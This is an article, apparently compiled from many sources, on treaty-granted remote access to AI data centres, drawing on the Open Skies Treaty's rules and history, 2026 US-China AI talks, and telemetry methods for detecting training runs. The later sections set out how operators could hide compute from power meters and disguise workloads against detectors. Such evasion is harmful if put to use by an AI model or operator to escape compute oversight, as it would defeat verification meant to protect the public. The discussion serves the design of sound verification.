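# Treaty-granted remote access to AI facilities as an alternative to tolerated cyber intrusion

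## Two ways to look inside a rival's AI facilities

Treaty-granted remote access to AI facilities is a possible arrangement under which one state lets another take limited readings, over a data link, from the data centres where it develops artificial intelligence. The purpose is to verify whether a rival is keeping to an agreement that restricts AI development. States already use a rougher method, breaking into each other's computers, which the targeted governments mostly tolerate. Negotiated access might replace these intrusions, or states might do both. No two states have set up such access for AI facilities, and nobody appears to have published a full proposal for it. The arguments for and against it therefore rest largely on analogy, especially with a treaty that lets states fly camera aircraft over each other's territory.

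### What an agreement would limit, and what a satellite can show

Companies train an AI model by running many thousands of chips together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the calculation this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Compute is attractive to regulate because it can be expressed as a number. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected a future agreement to need checks against two violations: a training run that passes an agreed FLOP threshold or lacks a licence, and a data centre that exceeds a cap on computing capacity or networking. They put the largest training runs of the day at about 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could also prescribe which training data or algorithms a developer may use, though such rules are much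 harder to express as numbers.

A newer idea concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately "pacing" this research. IFP, a US think tank, found the word vague and tried to define it more precisely. Under its proposal, experts would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and once a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making further automation safer. The building, the chips and the electricity bill could all stay the same under such a rule, and only the workload, meaning the job the chips are running, would change.

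Satellites are good at finding AI facilities but can't see inside them. They are the classic example of national technical means, the intelligence equipment a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. (Wasil and colleagues use the term more widely, to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence.) Commercial satellites already resolve details smaller than a metre, which Wasil and colleagues think is enough to pick out specialised cooling units. Infrared images could reveal the heat of a large cluster even where its owner has hidden it from ordinary cameras. A state determined to cheat could still build underground, pump the heat into a lake or spread the chips over several small sites.

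Even if nobody hides anything, a satellite image gives an analyst only an upper limit on what the site could do. Suppose, for illustration, that the site's size and cooling suggest its chips can sustain 10^20 FLOP per second, and that the treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The site could reach the treaty threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, so it could fit thirty-one forbidden runs into a year. It could also spend the whole year answering users' questions and do no forbidden runs. The two years would look much alike from orbit, because the same building would be giving off heat in both cases.

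Wasil and colleagues suggest that an observer who knew how much energy a data centre received could estimate roughly how many operations it performed, and so judge whether the site was too big. They doubt that coarse figures would expose a forbidden training run. They also briefly mention that a state might use grid data "obtained via espionage". An inspector inside the server hall could count the racks but, on their account, would probably need chips that keep activity logs to tell whether an unauthorised run had taken place. An observer who wants to know what the chips are running is therefore likely to need access to the machines themselves, with or without permission.

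### Intrusion and access compared

In tolerated intrusion, one state covertly enters another's computer networks without authorisation, and the target in practice puts up with it. In granted access, the host state agrees by treaty to let another state take remote readings from an AI facility, within stated limits. In both cases, the observing state takes the readings and the observed state owns or hosts the facility.

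"Tolerated" describes how states respond to intrusion and doesn't imply that they permit it. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, fairly summarised the American attitude when he told Code and Dagger, for its 2017 article *Russians Over Wichita*, that the United States "has long held that espionage on its own is fair game". A government with that view can't easily treat every foreign break-in as an outrage. When it finds an intruder, it removes him, perhaps complains, and carries on as before.

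Treaty-granted access to AI facilities does not exist yet, so this section models it on the Treaty on Open Skies, an agreement on observation flights with quotas and shared data. An AI version might work as follows. The observed state lists a data centre under the treaty, which makes it a declared facility; unlisted sites are undeclared. The observing state requests a session, which is one bounded period of access to one facility. The session counts against the observing state's active quota (the number of observations it may carry out) and the observed state's passive quota (the number it must accept). During the session, the observing state receives telemetry, meaning automatic measurements of the facility's operation such as power draw, chip activity counters and traffic volume. It receives only the types of telemetry on an agreed measurement list, which also caps how detailed each reading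 may be.

| | Tolerated intrusion | Granted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The observing state alone | Both states, by treaty |
| Who chooses the target | The observing state, from any network it can get into | The observing state, from the declared facilities and within its quota |
| What the observer sees | Whatever the break-in reaches, possibly including the model itself | Telemetry on the agreed measurement list |
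| Whether the other side knows | In general yes, in the particular case usually not | Yes, and it has the same data |

The arrangement in the right-hand column would clearly be more comfortable for the observed state. It is much less clear that it would satisfy the observing state, since intelligence gathered by spying is valuable partly because no one has removed anything from it first. A government that knows when the readings will happen can also plan what to run at that time.

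On the other hand, secrecy also has a disadvantage for the observing state. Code and Dagger's article pointed out that the tools for gathering intelligence from a network differ little from the tools for attacking it. If the operators of a large AI cluster discover foreign software on their management servers, they have no good way of telling whether it is there to read the job logs, copy the model, or wreck the cluster in a crisis. A treaty-granted session has a start, an end and a list of permitted readings, so the operators would at least know what the visitor had come for and could treat anything beyond the list as a breach.

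### The "Cyber Open Skies" discussion of 2017

The idea of applying the Open Skies bargain to computers came up before anyone was seriously negotiating about AI. Code and Dagger, a website on intelligence matters, asked three Americans whether rival states could ever agree to coordinated virtual tours of the servers from which they stage cyber operations, so that each could see part of the other's arsenal. The question concerned hacking tools, not AI facilities, and the answer was that such a scheme was almost certainly too hard for now but worth working towards.

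Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was unsure that the idea was viable but thought that states needed some such transparency about who was doing what. His main doubt was that no government could answer for everybody active on a given network, even in a joint operations centre where rivals could watch each other work. Russia's president had just said that "patriotic" private hackers might have meddled in the American election of 2016. By contrast, Inglis said, "Only so many people can generate an airplane." He described a slow route that would begin with exchanges between policy-level experts to build trust, continue with better cooperation among allies, and only then include rivals such as Russia and China.

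Healey saw definitions as the first problem, since cyber operations sit somewhere between espionage and military action. He thought that most of the techniques were already public, that governments were really holding back information from their own classified break-ins into adversaries' networks, and that a tour of the servers would risk exposing it. He was still the most willing of the three to try, because nothing else had worked and a cautious American offer might lead to some restraint.

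Adam Segal, who directed the cyberspace programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, did not expect inspections at all. He asked how a country that was given access to one server would know that there were no others. Open Skies worked in part because it covered limited regions and limited things, but the cyber world had "too many devices in too many places doing too many things".

Inglis's objection is much weaker when applied to AI. The clusters that train the largest models need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so few organisations can build one, and in this respect they are more like aircraft than malware. Segal's objection is also weaker, because satellites can find large sites but not staging servers, though a state may still have a data centre that it never declared. Healey's objection would apply to companies rather than spy agencies. Power readings from a data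 centre would not expose an agency's methods, but they might reveal something about how a company trains its models, which companies guard closely. Large AI facilities still look like a better candidate for an Open Skies arrangement than the cyber arsenals for which people first discussed it. That is an inference from the 2017 arguments, and none of the three men drew it.

### Where diplomacy stands

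The consent of the United States and China would matter most, and the two governments have only recently begun to talk regularly about AI. A meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, the two sides held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

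Xi's state visit to Washington later that month formalized the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", SI being Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, together with a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese version, with another round to follow in November. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quoted both governments' texts, which match closely except in their name for the technology. Neither passage sets a limit on AI development or provides a way to check one. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. Such a channel carries only what one government chooses to tell the other, so it cannot serve as a check.

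US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also brought up the alert channel again. The article does not mention verification. Exchanging testing practices is roughly the first step on Inglis's slow route, so this modest start does not count against access in the long run.

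Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The most definite result came from an interview the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Such guardrails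 would be a real change of position for Trump, who declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during the same trip. The Chinese account, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

When Bessent said that week that "remote access has been curtailed", he was talking about export controls. Chinese firms had been renting computing power in data centres outside China, and the US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules. That kind of remote access lets a customer use the chips, whereas the kind a treaty might grant would let a rival state read a few meters.

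Verification, then, is not on the public agenda. Reports up to late November mention one more meeting between the presidents, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but do not make clear whether the round of the dialogue due in November took place as a separate meeting. Outside government, opinion is split on whether verification should be on the agenda. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that US intelligence agencies develop unilateral means of monitoring compute, so it evidently expects to need both. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay well away from arms control. They think each side should share what it knows about testing and reducing risks, without making its own restraint depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed human control over the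 use of nuclear weapons. They argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement rather than the policy, which each side meant to follow anyway.

If that is the right model for AI, granted access serves no purpose, because nobody needs to read a rival's meters to confirm a policy the rival would follow anyway. Access becomes necessary when a state gives up something it would rather keep on condition that the other does too, and the two governments have announced no such bargain. IFP would presumably reply that verification takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the bargain before starting will have nothing ready.

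Companies have gone further than states in consenting to outside observers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. This is a domestic form of consented access, because the host agrees beforehand and knows who is looking. Unlike in the treaty version, the host is a company and the observer is not a rival power. If the Chinese government wanted to know what OpenAI's chips were running, it would gain nothing from the arrangement unless the evaluators' findings reached it in a form it had some reason to believe.

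## How the Open Skies Treaty worked and how its largest parties left

For nearly nineteen years, the Treaty on Open Skies gave the United States and Russia the right to photograph each other's territory from the air, with officers of the photographed country on board. Neither could easily dispute the pictures, because both could inspect the cameras, watch the flight and keep a copy. A government would need similar safeguards to trust readings from a rival's AI data centre. Both countries have since left the treaty, so anyone who borrows its rules should know which ones worked and whether any contributed to the departures.

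### From Eisenhower's offer to the first flight

President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed at the Geneva summit of July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their military sites, so that neither had to fear a surprise attack. The inspections might later support disarmament. The proposal contained few details. In *Open Skies*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) find it plausible that Washington saw no point in working out the details because it expected a refusal.

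The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, rejected the plan. He told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked, and he complained that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries, where the United States was building up a network of bases. Washington would also have learned much more than Moscow from aerial photographs, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and American bomber planners lacked accurate targets there. The same problem could arise with AI. If one government already knows a good deal about its rival's data centres and the rival knows little in return, the first government has the same reason to refuse.

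The idea then went unused for three decades while satellites took over much of the reconnaissance. At talks on military exercises in Stockholm in 1984–86, Soviet negotiators still dismissed such measures as "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data". The chief of the Soviet general staff dropped the objection twenty days before the talks closed. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies, partly to test how serious Mikhail Gorbachev was about openness. Bush's staff had planned a bilateral offer, but Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, argued for including the allies on both sides, and Bush included them.

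Before the negotiations, the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies judged that one Soviet-bloc overflight a week, or about fifty a year, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk, given enough warning. The treaty eventually obliged the United States to accept up to 42 a year.

Two conferences in 1990, in Ottawa and Budapest, settled little. Dunay and colleagues think the Soviet Union then made the Open Skies Treaty more attractive to everyone else by evading another 1990 agreement, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. That treaty capped the number of tanks and other heavy weapons in a defined area and let inspectors check. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved more than 55,000 pieces of equipment out of the area. Inspectors had no right to follow the equipment, but an aircraft with access to the whole country could at least observe it.

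Negotiations went much faster after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, and 26 states signed the treaty, most of them in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine did not ratify it until 2000–01, which delayed its entry into force until 1 January 2002. The signatories used the wait to fly nearly 400 trial missions and settle technical questions that the text left open. The first flights under treaty rules began in August 2002, thirteen years after Bush's speech, which would be an uncomfortably long delay for a treaty about AI.

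### One flight, step by step

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a copy of the treaty text, sets out a detailed timetable for observation flights. Suppose Canada wants to photograph part of Russia in a year when both are members. If its team will arrive at nine on Thursday morning, Canada must notify Russia and every other party by nine on Monday morning, because the treaty requires at least 72 hours' notice. The notification gives the team members' names, the point of entry and the approximate length of the flight, but it need not include the route.

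Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the message. It has the right to supply the aircraft itself, and if it chooses to, it identifies the plane in its reply. Soviet officials at Stockholm had feared that a foreign plane might carry hidden intelligence equipment, and this right addresses that fear. After a phase-in period, a host that supplies the plane must fit it with every permitted type of sensor, at or close to the best performance allowed, so that it can't give its visitors poor equipment. If Canada brings the plane, Russian inspectors check on its arrival that the sensor covers are still in place and may then examine the aircraft and its equipment.

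The Canadians submit their mission plan, which contains the route, only after they reach the airfield. If they submit it at noon on Thursday, Russia has until 4 p.m. to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides still disagree at 8 p.m., Canada may cancel the flight without it counting against its quota. Otherwise, the plane can take off at noon on Friday at the earliest, 24 hours after Canada submitted the plan. The flight must end within 96 hours of the scheduled arrival, which in this case means by 9 a.m. on Monday.

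So Russia has known for four days that somebody was coming, but for only one day where they would look. A day is enough to close the hangar doors but hardly enough to hide an army. (A data centre can change its workload much faster than that.)

The route may include any point on Russian territory. Russia can ask for changes because of the weather, the state of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, and it can warn of hazardous airspace, but it can't use a change to exclude a place. The Canadians have to fly the route they declared, within a maximum distance. They may not circle over a point or cross it twice unless Russia agrees. If the plane is Canadian, two Russian flight monitors and an interpreter fly on board, with a further monitor for each sensor control station on larger aircraft and longer flights.

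Nobody may transmit the recordings or take them off the plane until the flight is over. Both sides are present when the film or tape goes into a sealed container. If there is one original, Canada keeps it and Russia receives a first-generation copy. If there are two, the side that did not provide the plane picks first. Any other party can ask Canada for copies. Within a week of leaving Russia, Canada sends all the other parties a mission report that both sides have signed. Remote reading of a data centre could not include the ban on transmission, because it consists of transmitted data.

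### Rules a designer could copy

Under Article III, a state may not conduct more observation flights in a year than it is obliged to accept, a number called its passive quota. Any two states have the right to the same number of flights over each other. Large countries accept more flights. The passive quotas in the original text were 42 a year for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for countries such as Germany and Ukraine, and 2 for Portugal. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's commission in Vienna, lists area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance among the factors behind the quotas. The parties negotiate the distribution of flights every autumn.

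The parties started cautiously, with no state required to accept more than three quarters of its passive quota in the first distribution. Although entitlements were equal, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which received four over the United States. States seem to have been free to leave part of their entitlement unused.

Article III also stops one state from crowding out the others. A state's flights over any one country may not exceed half its own active quota or half that country's passive quota, whichever is smaller. With an active quota of 12, Germany could fly over Russia at most six times a year. The cap makes sense among thirty countries, many of which want to observe the same one. In a treaty between only the United States and China, it would prevent each side from using half the flights it had negotiated, so they would have to leave it out.

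Article IV is the part of the treaty most like an agreed measurement list. It permits four kinds of sensor and limits the resolution of each, meaning the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear as separate. Photographic and video cameras may resolve no better than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres, and radar three metres. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all parties, so that a technically advanced state can't collect pictures its partners can't match.

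*Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (Jones, 2021) recounts that the NATO countries first wanted to allow any sensor the host could inspect, while the Soviet Union proposed very primitive ones. They eventually agreed that an observer should be able to tell a tank from a truck, in any weather and at any hour. Telling the two apart required a resolution of 30 centimetres, and doing so at night or through cloud required more than ordinary cameras. It would be sensible to write an AI list in the same order, first fixing the question (is this cluster training a large model?) and then allowing only the detail needed to answer it.

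The treaty gives the parties ways to check and enforce these limits. A camera resolves finer detail from a lower altitude, so the treaty sets a minimum height for operating each sensor, and the host can forbid its use when the plane drops below that height. The host also provides a calibration target on the ground, and either side may ask the plane to fly over it. Any party can take part in certifying a new type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone uses them on a mission. The parties can update the list of sensors through the commission without ratifying an amendment, and Jones notes that in 2010 they used this power to begin moving from analogue to digital equipment. An AI treaty would probably need to use a similar power much sooner.

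Under Article VIII, a host may prohibit a flight that does not comply with the treaty, or one whose team arrives more than a day late. The host must state the facts immediately and send every party a written explanation within seven days. The refused flight counts against neither side's quota, so a host can't use up an observer's quota by refusing flights. An observer that cancels a flight because it rejects the host's changes must also explain its decision to the other parties. Article VIII is weak because it sets no penalty for an unjustified refusal, even though the refusal leaves the observer without pictures.

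The Open Skies Consultative Commission, which Article X established, hears such complaints and takes every decision by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. This presumably made the treaty easier to sign, because no government could be outvoted, but it also let any member stop the annual distribution of flights.

### The ban on electronic signals

Article IV(7) is the paragraph of the treaty that matters most for AI. It prohibits anyone on an observation aircraft from collecting, processing, retransmitting or recording electronic signals, except as needed for the agreed sensors and the aircraft itself to work. The aircraft may not carry equipment for doing so either. An Open Skies crew could photograph a data centre's roof, cooling plant and substation and record the heat coming off them, but it could not collect any signals from the site, including radio messages.

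Chip activity counters and traffic volumes are electronic data from inside the building. The Open Skies negotiators opened their entire territories to cameras but still banned aircraft from intercepting signals, which is a good deal less intrusive than collecting such data. The ban does not cover readings that a host agrees to send by cable, and no existing rule would prevent an AI agreement. But the ban is good evidence that these governments would accept observation only from outside. A diplomat who proposed remote access "on the Open Skies model" could fairly borrow the notice periods, quotas and shared copies. The treaty offers no precedent for the network readings, however, and the diplomat would have to win consent to them from scratch.

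### The record, and two quarrels over territory

Between 2002 and 2020 the parties flew more than 1,500 missions, and Jones reports that most caused no controversy. Smaller members, which flew few missions and had no aerial imagery of their own, could buy copies of other members' images at cost. The treaty also allows extra flights at a country's own request. During the fighting in eastern Ukraine, the Ukrainian government requested such flights over its territory to publicize Russian activity there.

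The serious disputes were about territory. In 2014 a Polish flight went back and forth over Kaliningrad, a small part of Russia on the Baltic coast that is separated from the rest of the country, and badly disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia responded by limiting flights over the region to 500 kilometres. Jones, who is generally sympathetic to how the treaty worked, thinks this limit stretched its provisions as far as they could go. The United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. The dispute may have been easing by February 2020, when Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly a route of about 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

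The dispute over Georgia was harder to settle because it was about whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia, are countries. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of any state that isn't a party. Russia recognises both regions as independent states and applied this rule along their borders. Accepting that would have meant treating them as states. Georgia suspended the treaty towards Russia, which the treaty does not allow, and the other members kept the dispute from escalating by arranging each year's quotas so that Russia never received a flight over Georgia.

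The arrangement failed for 2018. Russia obtained a flight over Georgia, Georgia withheld its consent to the entire distribution, and nobody flew an Open Skies mission that year. Under the treaty, a state's previous distribution stays in force if talks about it fail for three weeks, but this fallback did not keep the flights going. They resumed in 2019, after Russia had again ended up without a flight over Georgia.

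A dispute over one flight had stopped treaty flights for more than thirty countries. An agreement between the United States and China could run into similar trouble over a data centre in Taiwan, because the parties would have to agree on who declares it and acts as its host.

### Why the United States left

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020. The treaty requires members to meet whenever one of them announces its departure, and OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020) describes the meeting held that July. The meeting didn't change the outcome, and the United States left on 22 November.

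According to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*, the Trump administration argued that Russia was violating the treaty and that American or commercial satellites could supply the same imagery faster and for less money. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of using its flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States.

Jones thinks this last charge makes little sense because it accuses Moscow of doing what every member was free to do. He argues that all members had the same sensors and could fly over whatever they liked and use the data for any purpose. American negotiators had themselves insisted on this freedom when the Soviet delegation wanted to keep some areas off limits.

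Jones is right about where Russia could fly. The treaty opens every point of a country to view, including power stations, and Dunay and colleagues listed transport infrastructure and industry among the subjects of Open Skies images as early as 2004. But he goes too far in claiming that members could use the data for any purpose. Article IX, which he quotes in a footnote on another matter, says they may use it "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Planning an attack on the American power grid would be hard to justify as confidence-building. If Russia did this, the United States had a reasonable legal complaint, but proving it would have been very difficult because a photograph of a power station looks the same whatever its intended use.

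A rule about how a state may use data is therefore weak protection once the state has it. If a reading from an AI facility would help a rival copy a training method or plan sabotage, the host would do better to keep it off the measurement list than to rely on a promise.

Jones also doubts that the violations explain the withdrawal. Before Trump took office, he writes, the members were making progress on both territorial disputes in the commission, and the State Department raised only concerns in its annual reports. It then began making outright accusations of cheating, although the situation had not changed. He sees the exit as part of a wider rejection of multilateral agreements, along with the departures from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord. Jones is openly hostile to the Trump administration, so his reading of its motives should be treated with some caution. The dates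 support him on Kaliningrad, since Russia allowed the longer flight three months before the American notice. They don't support him on Georgia, because the members had only worked around the problem and had already lost a year of flights to it.

### Russia's exit and what remains

Russia at first said it would stay on certain conditions, including a promise that the remaining members would not pass their data to the United States. The allies were reluctant to give such assurances, and in January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting the domestic steps towards withdrawal. President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal bill in June, as Isachenkov reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The formal notice arrived on 18 June, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses Russian Federation's* (2021), and Russia could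 leave after the required six months.

The rule of reciprocity largely explains Russia's departure. Dunay and colleagues note that Soviet strategists had highly valued the chance to fly over the United States, which only the treaty gave them. After the United States left, Russia still had to admit flights by America's allies but could no longer fly over America itself. Jones suspected early in 2021 that regaining those flights might have been Russia's main aim all along. The treaty could continue among its other members without the two largest, but an AI agreement might have only two members, in which case the first exit would end it.

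The Open Skies Treaty is still in force. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining parties, whose representatives meet every month and have adopted more than 90 decisions since 1992. Bosnia and Herzegovina chaired the fifth review conference in Vienna, according to *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, October 2025).

Members were still scheduling flights in 2026. Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German flight over the country for May, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*, and a Romanian one for September, according to RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH u okviru „Otvorenog neba“*. The September plan closely followed the 1992 procedure. Bosnian specialists would inspect the sensors before the flight, a Bosnian team would join the crew, and the two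 sides would agree on the route after the Romanians landed in Sarajevo.

Belarus, a close ally of Russia, has remained a member. According to the broadcaster СТВ's *Беларусь остаётся участницей Договора об открытом небе*, a Belarusian diplomat told the review conference that Belarus had asked several countries about hiring an observation aircraft, and that they had ruled out any discussion in the current military and political situation. If this Belarusian account is accurate, Belarus can't easily use its right to observe, and the flights that continue seem to be mostly between countries with little reason to fear each other.

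## Which measurements a state would share

The shared measurements have to show whether a declared data centre is carrying out a training run above the agreed threshold, and should reveal as little else as possible. The options range from readings of the site's electricity meter, which would reveal very little, to the stored record of every job, which would give a rival much of a company's research.

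### A training run in numbers

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40 per cent of their top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). If a treaty used the same threshold, this site would cross it on the 29th day.

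To confirm the total, an observer has to establish four numbers and verify that the chips were training a model rather than doing something the treaty allows.

| What the observer must establish | Value in the example | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Roughly from site power, exactly from counters on every chip |
| Top speed of each chip | 10^15 FLOP per second | The maker's specification, if the observer knows the chip model and the number format in use |
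| Utilisation | 40 per cent | Counters on the chips' arithmetic units |
| Duration | 90 days | Any reading that covers the whole period |
| Purpose | Training | Fast power readings, chip counters, traffic or job records |

### Site power

A meter on the incoming power supply is the least intrusive option. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. If the meter then stays near 140 megawatts for 90 days, the observer can be fairly sure that the building contains around 100,000 busy chips, but it is much harder to establish what those chips are doing.

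Training differs physically from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. In training, the chips process each token (a word or part of one) and then work backwards through the model to adjust it, and this second step takes twice as much calculation as the first. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training needs three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. But the observer doesn't know how many tokens a site processed, and inference on three times as many tokens can use as much electricity as training.

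Nor can the observer reliably convert energy into FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a perfectly honest power meter would fail to rule out. The energy cost of an operation depends on the chip's voltage, on where the data sits in memory and on the number format, meaning how many digits the chip keeps for each number. They split the energy that the meter records into three parts:

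E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones. The average energy costs per operation are r_d and r_h, and E_0 is overhead such as cooling. The observer reads only E and must allow for a range of values in the costs and the overhead. An operator can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the savings on hidden work. The most that the energy budget leaves room for is:

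C_h = [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + (highest E_0 − lowest E_0)] ÷ lowest r_h

The hidden work must also fit into whatever machine time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a less precise, faster format. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, so it probably overstates how much could be hidden. But a schedule that matched the energy use of honest work could still hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. In the example, the site's capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and 0.41 of that is 3.2 × 10^26, slightly more than the entire training run. Newer chips may give different fractions, but an electricity meter's total is clearly not enough by itself to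 enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A fast power trace could reveal whether a site is training a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then slow down while they exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in simulated five-minute traces. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of traces without training. At that rate each site would produce about three false alarms a day, so an observer would have to combine many traces before complaining. Disguise made detection less reliable, though the most effective disguise also made training much more expensive. The larger doubt is that they tested the method only on simulated power. Other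 loads with a similar cycle can also trigger false alarms.

A rival would learn little from a monthly energy total that satellites and grid data don't already suggest. A power trace with two readings a second would reveal more, including when a training run started, how often it crashed and how long each step took. The rival might be able to use the step time and the size of the cluster to infer something about how efficiently the company trains.

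### Counters on the chips

Nvidia's chips already have counters that track their activity. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to data-centre machines with eight chips, and fitted a random forest (a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees) to distinguish training from all other work. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. When they left one chip model out of the fitting and tested the program on it, the program still classified more than 99 per cent of ordinary work correctly. It was less accurate on types of disguised work that were not in the fitting data, and in the hardest case it detected less than half.

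About 3 per cent of the work that wasn't training was wrongly flagged as training. On a site with 100,000 chips, that would mean some 3,000 wrongly flagged chips at any moment. An observer would do better to judge large groups of chips together, since a training run big enough to matter occupies thousands of them at once.

Counters would also fill most of the gaps in the calculation, provided that the treaty names the right ones. The standard utilisation counter records the share of time in which a chip is doing anything. It can read close to 100 per cent while the chip performs only 40 per cent of its maximum arithmetic, and an observer who mistook the first figure for the second would estimate the example run at nearly 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The agreed measurement list should therefore include activity in the arithmetic units, which newer Nvidia monitoring tools can report.

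Rahman and Tajdari call their readings, which exclude model weights (the internal numbers that training produces), training data and settings, privacy-preserving. A rival could still learn a good deal from them. The memory in use across a group of chips suggests the size of the model, and the split between training, inference and idle time shows how a company uses its chips, its most expensive asset.

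Another weakness of the counters is that the operator's own software reports them. An observer could instead clamp a current probe to the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

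In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether supply current could show that a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a program solely to the permitted work, which was inference and idling. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of training, although none had been used to fit it. Run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

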